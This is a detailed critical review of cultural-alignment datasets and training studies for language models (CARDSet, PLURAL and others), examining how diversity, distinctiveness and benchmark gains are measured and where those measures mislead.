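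Self-BLEU measures repeated wording in a dataset. It is based on BLEU, a score developed for machine translation that calculates what share of a text's word sequences also occur in reference texts. BLEU calculates this share separately for each sequence length, usually one to four words, takes the geometric mean, and lowers the score of texts that are shorter than the references. Self-BLEU scores each example with the rest of the dataset as references, then averages the results.

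For instance, "Children should always obey their parents" shares five of its six words, three of its five two-word sequences and one of its four three-word sequences with "Children should never obey their parents". Using sequences of up to three words, the score is the cube root of 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4, or 0.5. "Sons and daughters must do as mother and father say" has no words in common with the first sentence and scores 0, although it means nearly the same. Self-BLEU can therefore rate a contradiction as more repetitive than a paraphrase.

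The measure still detects crude copying. CultureLLM, which contains many rewordings, has by far the highest score. CARDSet has the second lowest even though its samples are long, and long samples contain more sequences that might match by chance. But a developer could lower any dataset's score by having a model paraphrase the samples, which would add no new ideas.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the models that generated PLURAL's questions had given similar people the same scenario, for example one stock dilemma for every elderly Japanese man who values family. They grouped respondents with similar backgrounds and values and compared the questions written for them. Only 3.3% of 150,070 pairs had an embedding similarity above 0.75.

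Their example of a pair at 0.75 makes this less reassuring. In one question, a farmer asks whether caring for elderly parents can come before military service for Zimbabwe, and in the other, a mother of two who is her household's only breadwinner asks what to do if she is called up to defend the country. Agarwal and colleagues consider these different scenarios on a broad common theme, but both are about the same conflict between family and country. The 3.3% would also not be a small share if the pairs mixed all 41 groups of survey questions, because only about one pair in 41 (2.4%) would then concern the same group.

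The same idea can also recur under different topics, where embeddings are unlikely to detect it. Yao and colleagues asked models trained on CARDSet about cutting off family, the death penalty, honesty and a difficult boss, and published some of the replies. All four Chinese replies appeal to harmony. The Korean replies about the death penalty and the boss both appeal to "jeong", an emotional bond. A few abridged replies from trained models are only weak evidence that CARDSet itself relies on a few themes. A developer could test for this by labelling the value behind each answer and calculating the Vendi score from the labels instead of the full texts.

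### Distance between cultures

The similarity between cultures in the table needs to be read alongside the similarity within a culture. CultureLLM scores 0.246 on both, so two of its examples from the same culture are on average no more alike than two from different cultures. The gap between the two scores is a fairer way to compare the datasets. It is largest for CultureData (0.072), followed by CARDSet (0.049), CultureBank (0.042) and CulturePark (0.012).

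Differences in subject matter can create such a gap on their own. CultureLLM uses the same survey questions for every culture, which makes its texts similar even when the answers conflict. CultureData merges sources that cover different countries, including CLIcK, which covers only Korea. If one country's examples are test questions and another's are descriptions of etiquette, the dataset would score very well on this measure regardless of what people in the two countries value. Comparing answers to the same question removes this problem, and CAReDiO already generates answers from other countries for each of its questions.

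Yao and colleagues also measured the distances between the cluster centres for China, Japan and South Korea, where each country's centre is the average of its examples' vectors. The mean distance was 0.47 for CARDSet and 0.29 for CulturePark. They then plotted the examples with t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. In the plots, the three countries formed separate clusters for CARDSet but overlapped for CulturePark.

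Centre distance adds less information than it seems to. For vectors of length 1,

(distance between centres)² = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B.

Applying this to the averages in the table gives a distance of about 0.31 for CARDSet and 0.15 for CulturePark. Oddly, three neighbouring countries are further apart than the average pair of cultures. The two sets of figures may use different embeddings or definitions of distance, but CARDSet has the larger distance in both.

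The comparison may also be circular, because Yao and colleagues measured the centre distances with the same embedding model that CAReDiO uses to score distinctiveness. CARDSet's examples were therefore chosen partly because this model's vectors set them apart, while CulturePark's were not. The advantage was probably small, because a version of CARDSet built with a language model as the classifier had almost the same similarities, 0.257 within cultures and 0.205 between them. Measuring the distances with an unrelated embedding model would show whether the choice of model affected the result.

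Country names could have a larger effect. If every Japanese example begins with "In Japan", their vectors all shift in roughly the same direction. Averaging cancels the differences between individual examples but keeps this shift, so the centres move apart. The published replies from models trained on CARDSet often mention the country. The British reply about honesty cites a concept called "keeping it British", which seems to be invented.

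### Predicting a respondent's country

Agarwal and colleagues could compare PLURAL's generated data with the survey answers it was based on. They took 100 respondents from each of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe) and trained a simple classifier to predict a respondent's country from the survey answers. It was correct for 89.4% of respondents held out of training, compared with 20% for guessing.

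They then replaced the survey answers with the text generated from them. For each triplet, they turned the preferred and dispreferred answers into vectors and subtracted one from the other. They averaged the differences over roughly 50 triplets per respondent and trained the same type of classifier on the averages. Its accuracy was 78.0%, so the generated text retains much of the information about country.

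A dataset can pass a test that pools many triplets for each person even if almost every triplet is only weakly distinctive. Suppose a classifier can choose correctly between two countries only 55% of the time from one answer. With 100 such answers, if they were independent, it would be right about 84% of the time.

Place names and stereotypes could also contribute to the 78%. Agarwal and colleagues told the generating models to personalise the questions and answers with the respondent's demographic details. These details appeared explicitly in 78% of the 50 triplets they checked by hand. The two Zimbabwean questions mention Zimbabwe, Harare and Matabeleland North.

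They argue that subtraction removes these traces. If both answers mention Harare, its effect on the two vectors should largely cancel. But this works only if the trace is equally strong in both. Let c be the trace of the country and v the position an answer takes. If the preferred answer's vector is c + v and the dispreferred one's is c − v, the difference is 2v, with no trace of the country. If the dispreferred answer carries only 0.8c, the difference is 2v + 0.2c. Averaging over 50 triplets cancels random variation between scenarios but leaves the 0.2c, which a classifier can use.

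Stereotypes are more likely than place names to appear in only one of the answers. Agarwal and colleagues found Japanese concepts such as "oyakoko" (devotion to parents) and "meiwaku" (trouble caused to others) in the data, and counted them as signs of cultural depth. If a model uses such concepts to defend whatever position a Japanese respondent takes, they will occur mainly in the preferred answers. Subtraction would then not remove them, and the classifier could identify Japan from reasons that no respondent gave.

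The real survey answers probably account for part of the 78%, since they identify the country well on their own, but the test can't show how large that part is. To find out, a developer could give the generating model a Japanese respondent's survey answers with a Brazilian's demographic details, then see which country the classifier predicts from the output. If the classifier usually predicts Brazil, it depends on names and stereotypes. An easier check is to train the classifier on the users' requests alone, which shouldn't reveal much about values.

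Chakraborty and colleagues report that researchers who build datasets on how people use language tend to avoid explicit cultural cues, because these cues can create shortcuts in evaluation.

### Variation within a country

PLURAL's other check is whether respondents from the same country still differ from one another in the generated text. Agarwal and colleagues measured the distance between every two respondents in a country, once from their survey answers and once from the generated text. They divided each distance by the average for its dataset, because the two kinds of distance have different scales, and then compared the two distributions. The average Wasserstein distance between the distributions was 0.051, or about 5% of the typical distance between two respondents.

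Dividing each distance by the average distance hides any uniform flattening. Suppose three pairs of people are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 apart in the survey, and generation shrinks each distance to a tenth, giving 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. After division, both sets are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so the measured mismatch is zero.

The comparison also does not account for which respondents are close to each other. If a developer shuffled the triplets among the Indian respondents so that each got someone else's, the distribution of distances would not change, although no one's triplets would match their survey answers. A stronger test would compare the distances pair by pair, to check whether two people with similar survey answers also have similar triplets.

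Even without such errors, 0.051 may not be small. After the division, most distances are probably close to 1. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in the survey and 0.16 in the generated data, the Wasserstein distance is only about 0.05, even though the distances in the generated data are 60% more spread out. The result is therefore only weak evidence that diversity was preserved.

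### Ratings by native speakers

None of these measures can show whether a claim about a culture is true. To check this, Yao and colleagues recruited three native annotators per country through a professional vendor, with some variety in age and gender. The annotators rated samples from the datasets for accuracy, from 1 to 5, and salience, from 1 to 3. CARDSet scored highest on both.

Accuracy was meant to measure how far a sample reflects consensus in the culture, but the scale also rewards distinctiveness and detail. A culturally neutral answer scores only 2, an answer that fits the culture but gives few details scores 3, and a 4 requires distinct cultural features with added details or examples. CultureData's samples, at about 17 words each, have little room for such features and details, so some of CARDSet's lead may reflect the length of its samples.

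The salience scale is closer to representativeness. Central values and core beliefs score 3 and surface customs such as food or clothing score 2, so the dataset of dishes and festivals would score lower than one about central values. But culturally neutral content scores only 1, and a statement that family comes first would probably get that score. CAReDiO's prompts call for distinctive answers, which gives its data an advantage on both scales.

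Yao and colleagues report that pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. In their breakdown by country, which appears to cover ratings of models' replies on the accuracy scale, only the Chinese annotators reached that level. The Polish annotators agreed 71% of the time and the Japanese 68%. Two people rating at random, each giving 80% of replies a 4 and the rest a 3, would also agree 68% of the time. If each annotator is right about the prevailing view 75% of the time, and they err independently, the majority of a three-person panel will still be wrong about 16% of the time.

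### Combining the measures

A dataset that scores well on one measure for the wrong reason will usually fail another. The table gives five invented examples.

| The flaw | Where the dataset would score well | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about food and festivals, with no values | Cultural points, Vendi score, country prediction | Salience ratings |
| Generic advice with local names added | Centre distance, country prediction | Country prediction with names removed |
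| A few stock themes applied to every topic | Self-BLEU, centre distance, ratings of single samples | Vendi score on the values behind the answers |
| Different topics for each country | Similarity between cultures, centre distance | Comparing answers to the same question |
| Believable stereotypes | All the automatic measures | Ratings by a varied panel, comparison with surveys |

Stereotypes are the hardest flaw to detect, because a language model that reproduces them will extract them as valid cultural points, and a classifier will rate them as highly distinctive. If the World Values Survey covers a topic, a developer can calculate the cultural fixation index for the matching question. If the dataset shows a sharp contrast between Japan and China on a question where the index is close to zero, the contrast probably came from the model.

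For topics that surveys don't cover, the developer needs raters from more than one country. Ten Chinese and ten Korean raters could read the same answers, with all names removed, and judge whether most people in their own country would agree with each one. If the Chinese raters accept an answer and the Korean raters reject it, the answer is representative of China and distinctive from Korea. If both groups accept it, the developer can keep it as a shared answer instead of marking it down for being neutral. Having all 20 raters judge 200 answers, at 30 seconds per judgement and $12 an hour, would cost about $400, not counting recruitment and translation.

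## Experiments that train models on cultural data

Researchers train a model on the data and test whether its answers move closer to those of people in the target culture, because checking the examples alone can't show what a model will learn from them. They also need to compare the result with that of naming the country in a prompt, which takes much less work.

### Seven datasets against a short prompt

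Yao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B on CARDSet and six other datasets: CultureLLM, CulturePark, CultureSPA, CultureBank, CultureInstruct and CultureData. They trained the proprietary model GPT-4.1 on only CARDSet and CultureBank. Most datasets supplied about 1,000 examples for each of 15 cultures, but CultureBank and CultureInstruct mix the cultures. As a baseline, they gave the models without this training a role-play prompt, which told each model that it was a chatbot from the relevant country and knew that country's culture very well.

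Four benchmarks produced five scores:

- **CulturalBench** has an easy version, in which the model picks one of four options, and a hard version, in which it judges each option true or false and must get all four right.
- **PRISM** supplied questions related to values. A judging model rated each answer from 1 to 5.
- **GlobalOpinionQA** supplied questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys, again scored against each country's most common answer.
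- **The WVS test** measures how close a model's answers to 260 survey questions are to the country's.

The table shows the average of the five scores, with the PRISM rating multiplied by 20 to put it on the same scale as the others.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no country named | 52.45 | 53.18 | 57.76 | 61.10 |
| Untrained, role-play prompt | 59.39 | 59.44 | 68.62 | 72.35 |
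| Best of the other datasets | 59.05 | 60.43 | 68.67 | 72.04 |
| CARDSet | 63.07 | 62.51 | 70.04 | 73.37 |

CARDSet came first for every model, but its lead over the role-play prompt was smaller for Gemma (1.4 points) and GPT-4.1 (1.0) than for Llama (3.7) and Qwen (3.1). The other datasets did much worse. Training on them beat the prompt in only 2 of 19 combinations of dataset and model, once by just 0.05 points.

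The choice of model also affected scores more than the choice of data. With the role-play prompt, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored higher than Gemma after training on CARDSet. GPT-5, which Yao and colleagues could not fine-tune, had the study's highest average score with the same prompt, 74.09.

The gain for GPT-4.1 is doubtful. In seven of 14 countries, its PRISM ratings after training on CARDSet match its role-play ratings to three decimal places. Its scores on the Pew questions are identical to those of the CultureBank version, also in seven of 14 countries. Yao and colleagues may have trained GPT-4.1 on CARDSet for only some countries and filled the gaps with other results. More than half of the 1.0-point gain comes from the Pew questions, and about two-thirds of that portion comes from countries with duplicated scores.

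### Where the gain comes from

The next table splits CARDSet's gain over the role-play prompt by benchmark.

| Gain over role-play | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench, easy | 2.55 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| CulturalBench, hard | 1.45 | 3.47 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| PRISM rating × 20 | 12.60 | 10.14 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 1.87 | 0.40 | 3.41 | 2.88 |
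| WVS | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.74 | −0.19 |

For the two small models, about two-thirds of the gain comes from the PRISM ratings. Answers seem to get higher ratings when they are visibly cultural. When the prompt didn't mention a country, all five models in the study scored between 2.05 and 2.19, although GPT-5 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B. The judging model probably applied a standard like the human annotators' accuracy scale, on which a neutral answer gets a 2. If so, a model that learns from CARDSet to stress what is unique to a country will get higher ratings whether or not its advice is better.

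The human evaluation has the same weakness because it used the same accuracy scale. Native annotators from the United States, China, Japan and Poland rated 100 answers per country and consistently preferred those of the model trained on CARDSet.

Gains on the knowledge questions were small in absolute terms. Judging by the country scores, the easy version of CulturalBench had 501 questions for these 15 countries, from 15 for Romania to 59 for China. Qwen's 1.1-point gain over role-play on that version is a net gain of seven correct answers. Compared with the untrained model without a prompt, the average gain was 1.47 points, with a standard deviation between countries of 6.88. The standard error is therefore about 1.8 points, so the average gain could easily be due to chance.

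Yao and colleagues also varied the amount of data from 100 to 2,000 examples, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Performance rose steadily, and the first examples added helped most, but the PRISM rating peaked with as few as 100. This is encouraging for teams with small budgets, but 100 examples can't cover much of a culture, so the model may mainly have learned a style of answering.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When Qwen was trained on data it had written itself for six countries, its PRISM rating rose from 3.47 with role-play to 4.00 after training, while the other four scores each rose by less than a point. A model can learn from its own text to bring up its existing associations with Mexico more readily, but it can't learn new facts about the country that way. Bringing up those associations helps if they are accurate and does harm if they are stereotypes.

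The gains in the sample-size curve may have slowed either because the model had learned enough or because the later examples, which had lower scores, were worse. Training on 100 randomly chosen examples would help separate the two explanations.

### What each score contributes

Yao and colleagues tested their two objectives separately by building versions of the data that used only the representativeness score or only the distinctiveness score. They trained Qwen on each version and left the WVS test out of the average.

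| | CulturalBench, easy | CulturalBench, hard | PRISM rating | GlobalOpinionQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | 72.38 | 36.73 | 3.364 | 55.83 | 58.05 |
| Representativeness only | 74.53 | 38.70 | 3.478 | 54.94 | 59.43 |
| Distinctiveness only | 72.18 | 38.14 | 3.436 | 54.95 | 58.50 |
| Both | 73.48 | 40.20 | 3.871 | 56.23 | 61.83 |

Representativeness helped more than distinctiveness, and using both worked best. About four-fifths of the increase from 59.43 to 61.83 came from the PRISM ratings, and the score on the easy knowledge questions fell. On the Pew questions, the versions that used only one of the two scores did slightly worse than the prompt alone.

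Combining the two scores improves on role-play by 3.8 points, about twice the sum of the gains from each score alone (1.4 and 0.5). This is surprising because the scores measure nearly the same property. Some of the extra gain may come from more varied examples, since the full method also has a term for diversity, which the single-score versions, as Yao and colleagues describe them, leave out.

The experiment also lacks the most informative comparison, a version without scoring. The prompts already ask for representative and distinctive answers, so randomly chosen answers might do nearly as well as the highest-scoring ones, in which case developers could skip the scoring.

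### Telling China, Japan and South Korea apart

Capturing what is distinctive about a country should matter most when comparing it with neighbouring countries. Yao and colleagues trained separate Qwen models for China, Japan and South Korea, once with CARDSet and once with CulturePark, and tested every model on the Pew questions for all three countries. If training captures what is particular to a country, that country's model should do best on its questions. The table compares each country's model with the average of the other two on the same questions.

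| Questions for | CulturePark, own model | CulturePark, other two | CARDSet, own model | CARDSet, other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 52.4 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 45.2 |
| Japan | 53.4 | 51.9 | 54.6 | 48.2 |
| South Korea | 51.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 51.6 |

The average gap is 5.3 points with CARDSet and 2.4 with CulturePark, and CARDSet's gap is larger for all three countries. This is the study's best evidence that the data makes models more specific to a culture, because a general tendency to mention local customs would not help a model choose the right survey option. The evidence is weak for South Korea, where the Japanese model trained on CARDSet answered the Korean questions better than the Korean model did (53.7 against 52.5).

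Yao and colleagues also found that, on questions where the countries' most common answers differ, the CARDSet models chose the other country's answer 31.9% of the time on average and the CulturePark models 34.8%. The Japanese model was an exception, choosing it more often after training on CARDSet (33.7%) than on CulturePark (30.9%).

These results are less certain because the study reports two different sets of scores for the CulturePark models. In its main results, the models score 53.7 for China, 55.2 for Japan and 53.7 for South Korea, which is 1.3 to 2.3 points higher than in this test. With the higher scores, CulturePark would beat CARDSet on Japan's and South Korea's own questions. If the two sets come from repeated runs, chance alone can move a country's score by about as much as many of the gains in the study.

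### Survey questions in both training and testing

CultureLLM, CulturePark and CultureSPA all draw on the WVS, so high scores on the WVS may reflect memorized questions. To limit this leakage, Yao and colleagues removed the WVS items from GlobalOpinionQA, leaving only the Pew items. But CulturePark also starts from Pew questions and answers, so those items may overlap with CulturePark's training data.

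Training on survey-based data did not consistently produce the best scores on survey-style tests. After training on CulturePark, Qwen scored 57.8 on the WVS test, down from 59.7 before training. CultureLLM raised its score to 65.5, only half a point above role-play. On the Pew questions, Qwen scored highest after training on CultureInstruct, which comes from web text. Yao and colleagues suggest that CultureLLM has an inherent advantage on survey-style tests, which is plausible, but these scores show little sign of a large one.

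In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on CultureLLM's survey data for ten cultures defined by language. They then had the models judge whether social media posts and other texts were offensive, using 68,607 texts from 59 datasets. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 30.0 to 28.0 after training. The base version, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, improved from 23.8 to 27.2, but it also gave fewer unusable answers. Adilazuarda and colleagues therefore attribute its gain to better instruction-following rather than a better grasp of values.

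They then tried adding text with more context, from Wikipedia articles about each culture and from NormAd, a collection of social norms illustrated with everyday situations. To measure distinctiveness, they divided the score of each culture's model on that culture's texts by the best score any of the ten models achieved on those texts, and averaged the results. If the Korean model scores 36 on Korean texts and the highest score is the Turkish model's 40, Korea gets 0.9.

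The first number in each cell below is this distinctiveness score. The second is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS only | 0.76 / 43 | 0.81 / 45 | 0.92 / 68 |
| Wikipedia only | 0.81 / 26 | 0.83 / 8 | 0.89 / 58 |
| NormAd only | 0.85 / 20 | 0.79 / 8 | 0.91 / 66 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 / 49 | 0.80 / 47 | 0.90 / 68 |
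| WVS and NormAd | 0.89 / 50 | 0.83 / 55 | 0.94 / 68 |
| All three | 0.76 / 53 | 0.73 / 65 | 0.86 / 67 |

Combining WVS with NormAd was the only approach that improved distinctiveness over survey data alone for all three models. Adding Wikipedia to the survey data improved it slightly for Llama and reduced it for Gemma and Qwen, and using all three sources improved it for none of them. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the narratives consistently improve distinctiveness over survey data alone. WVS with NormAd also raised Llama's score on the offensiveness test from 29.6 (given as 28.0 elsewhere in the paper) to 40.9, but changed Gemma's and Qwen's scores by less than a point.

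The distinctiveness score has a serious flaw. If training had no effect and all ten models were identical, the score would be a perfect 1.0, because each culture's own model would tie for best. Qwen's high values may mean that its ten models barely differ. The gap between a culture's own model and the others, shown in the table for China, Japan and South Korea, is a better measure because it would be zero for identical models.

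Random guessing on MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so forgotten facts can't fully explain Gemma's score of 8. Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker instruction-following. The table fits this explanation, since the survey data uses fixed-option questions much like MMLU's, and every mixture that includes it avoids the collapse. Yao and colleagues found a similar effect with CultureInstruct. It cut Gemma's score on the hard version of CulturalBench from 46.6 to 18.2, but on the easy version only from 82.1 to 76.2, so the model still had most of the knowledge.

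### PLURAL and the GLOBE scores

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO on PLURAL's triplets to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models against scores from the GLOBE study, which is unrelated to the survey behind their training data. GLOBE's researchers surveyed more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies and scored each society on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and uncertainty avoidance. The test has 900 dilemmas, with 100 for each dimension. One example is whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward merit. GPT-5 Mini rates each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. A model's error is the distance between its average rating on a dimension and its country's GLOBE score, averaged over the nine dimensions.

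Training on PLURAL reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). For India, the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943 points on the seven-point scale. Community Alignment produced a moderate improvement for India and none for Brazil, although it supplied two to three times as many training pairs. Training on PLURAL did not damage general knowledge. The Brazilian version scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 63.2% before training.

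Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the survey answers themselves made a difference for India. They used the same models and the same two steps to generate triplets from about 1,300 invented personas that mention India, taken from a collection called PersonaHub. With about 5,000 triplets each, the PersonaHub data reduced the error by 7% and PLURAL reduced it by 18%. This is good evidence for starting from a survey, but the personas lacked both survey questions and survey answers, so PLURAL's advantage could come partly from its focus on 41 groups of questions about values. A stricter test would keep the Indian respondents and questions but use answers from another country.

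Another result shows why such a test is needed. The five countries' GLOBE profiles differ from one another by 0.494 points on average, but the five trained models' profiles differ by only 0.089, or 18% as much. If two models' profiles are 0.089 apart, their errors for any one country can't differ by more than 0.089. A model trained for another country and that far from the Indian model would therefore have an error of at most 1.03 for India, still 21% better than the untrained model. About three-quarters of the Indian model's improvement would then not be specific to India. The exact share depends on how far the Indian model is from the others, since 0.089 is an average.

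Agarwal and colleagues attribute this compression to the training method, because SFT on the same data preserved more of the difference between countries (23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two). The preference pairs may also contribute, since PLURAL's dispreferred answers don't represent another country's view. CAReDiO generates answers from other countries that could serve as the rejected half of each pair, but Yao and colleagues used only SFT, to match earlier work. Neither study tested DPO on pairs that contrast two cultures, though DPO seems best suited to that use.

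Results also varied by dimension and by model. On average, the five countries' models improved on seven of the nine dimensions, hardly changed on gender egalitarianism, and got worse on humane orientation, which concerns kindness and generosity. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models harder to change on gender, since matching some countries' values would mean endorsing unequal rights to work. When they trained two versions of Qwen2.5 for Brazil, the error fell by only 6% to 7%, though they had not adjusted the training settings for those models.

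### The human evaluation of PLURAL

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan. Each evaluator read ten dilemmas with answers from two models and, for each dilemma, chose the answer more typical of values commonly held in their country. The figures are estimated probabilities that an evaluator would choose the answer from the model trained on PLURAL.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
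|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 0.62 | 0.52 | – | 0.57 |

The results for Brazil and the overall result against Community Alignment were not statistically significant. The dilemmas were also unusual, because for each comparison Agarwal and colleagues used the 36 of 900 prompts on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. This selection doesn't favour either model, since either could have scored higher, but it makes the differences easier to see. On an ordinary question, the two answers would often be nearly interchangeable, and the probability would probably be closer to 0.5.

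Evaluators judged what is typical of their country, so an answer that fits a stereotype could also win. One dilemma concerned a promotion that would mean competing with several coworkers. A Japanese evaluator might choose the answer against applying because it matches Japan's reputation for harmony, even if she and most of her colleagues would apply. Agarwal and colleagues also asked evaluators which answer fitted their own values, but did not analyse the responses because the samples were too small to represent a population.

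The untrained model in this comparison received a neutral prompt that didn't name the country. The evaluation therefore shows that evaluators in India and Japan can notice the effect of training, but not that training works better than naming the country in the prompt.

### When a prompt is enough

The two studies' results on prompting seem to conflict, although both used Llama 3.1 8B. Yao and colleagues found that the role-play prompt raised the model's average by 6.9 points. Agarwal and colleagues found that telling the model the user was from the country reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

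Most of this conflict comes from the measures. Almost 90% of Llama's 6.9-point gain came from the PRISM ratings, which are higher for answers with visible cultural content. On the Pew questions, the same role-play prompt lowered Llama's accuracy from 54.5 to 54.1. The prompts also differed, as Yao and colleagues told the model to answer as a chatbot from the country, while Agarwal and colleagues told it not to mention the country. Once visible cultural content is set aside, both studies suggest that this small model gains little from a country prompt.

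In another test, Agarwal and colleagues put the country's nine GLOBE scores in the prompt and explained each dimension. Although they used the same scores to calculate the error, the model often did no better than with a neutral prompt. It apparently couldn't turn a score of, say, 5.2 for assertiveness into a suitable decision about a promotion.

Larger models respond more strongly to prompts that use role-play or name a country. With role-play, GPT-5's score on the Pew questions rose from 46.3 to 60.1, the largest gain of any model in Yao and colleagues' study. Naming the country also more than halved the map error of the four frontier models that Daryani and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1 is a partial exception, since role-play raised its WVS score by 9 points but its accuracy on the Pew questions by only 1 point.

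Based on these results, the case for training is strongest for small models, which developers may need for cost or privacy reasons. Agarwal and colleagues' trained models also worked without any mention of the country, which helps if nobody can be relied on to supply it. But they require separate weights for each country and a way to choose between them for each user, whereas a single prompted model can serve every country.

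### How far to trust the tests

All these comparisons assume that the tests measure a stable property of the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined that assumption for survey-style evaluations in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked whether a model's measured alignment stays the same when the question format changes, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably steer a model towards a culture. They found problems with all three, and found that small changes in method could change an evaluation's conclusion.

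The same caution applies to the training studies. CulturePark's scores for Japan and South Korea changed by about two points between two parts of the same paper. PLURAL's models moved closer to their target countries on most dimensions but further away on another, so a test of only a few dimensions could have shown either improvement or decline. To separate real gains from chance, a developer would need to train several models on the same data, vary the format of the questions and report the spread of the results.

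Open-ended questions avoid fixed options but depend on a judge to score the answers. Agarwal and colleagues compared GPT-5 Mini's scores with those of two stronger models and found very high agreement (a weighted kappa of at least 0.92, where 1 is perfect), which shows that the scoring is consistent. They did not compare the scores with human scores, relying instead on the validation by the test's original developers.

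None of the main scores in these studies rewards a model for reflecting disagreement within a country. In the GLOBE test, a model whose answers all score 4 gets the same average as one whose answers are half 1s and half 7s. GlobalOpinionQA even penalises varied answers. If 55% of a country's people agree with a statement and 45% disagree, a model that always agrees is marked correct every time, while one that agrees 55% of the time, as the people do, is marked correct only 55% of the time. A developer who used this benchmark to choose between two datasets would therefore prefer the one that leaves out the minority's views.
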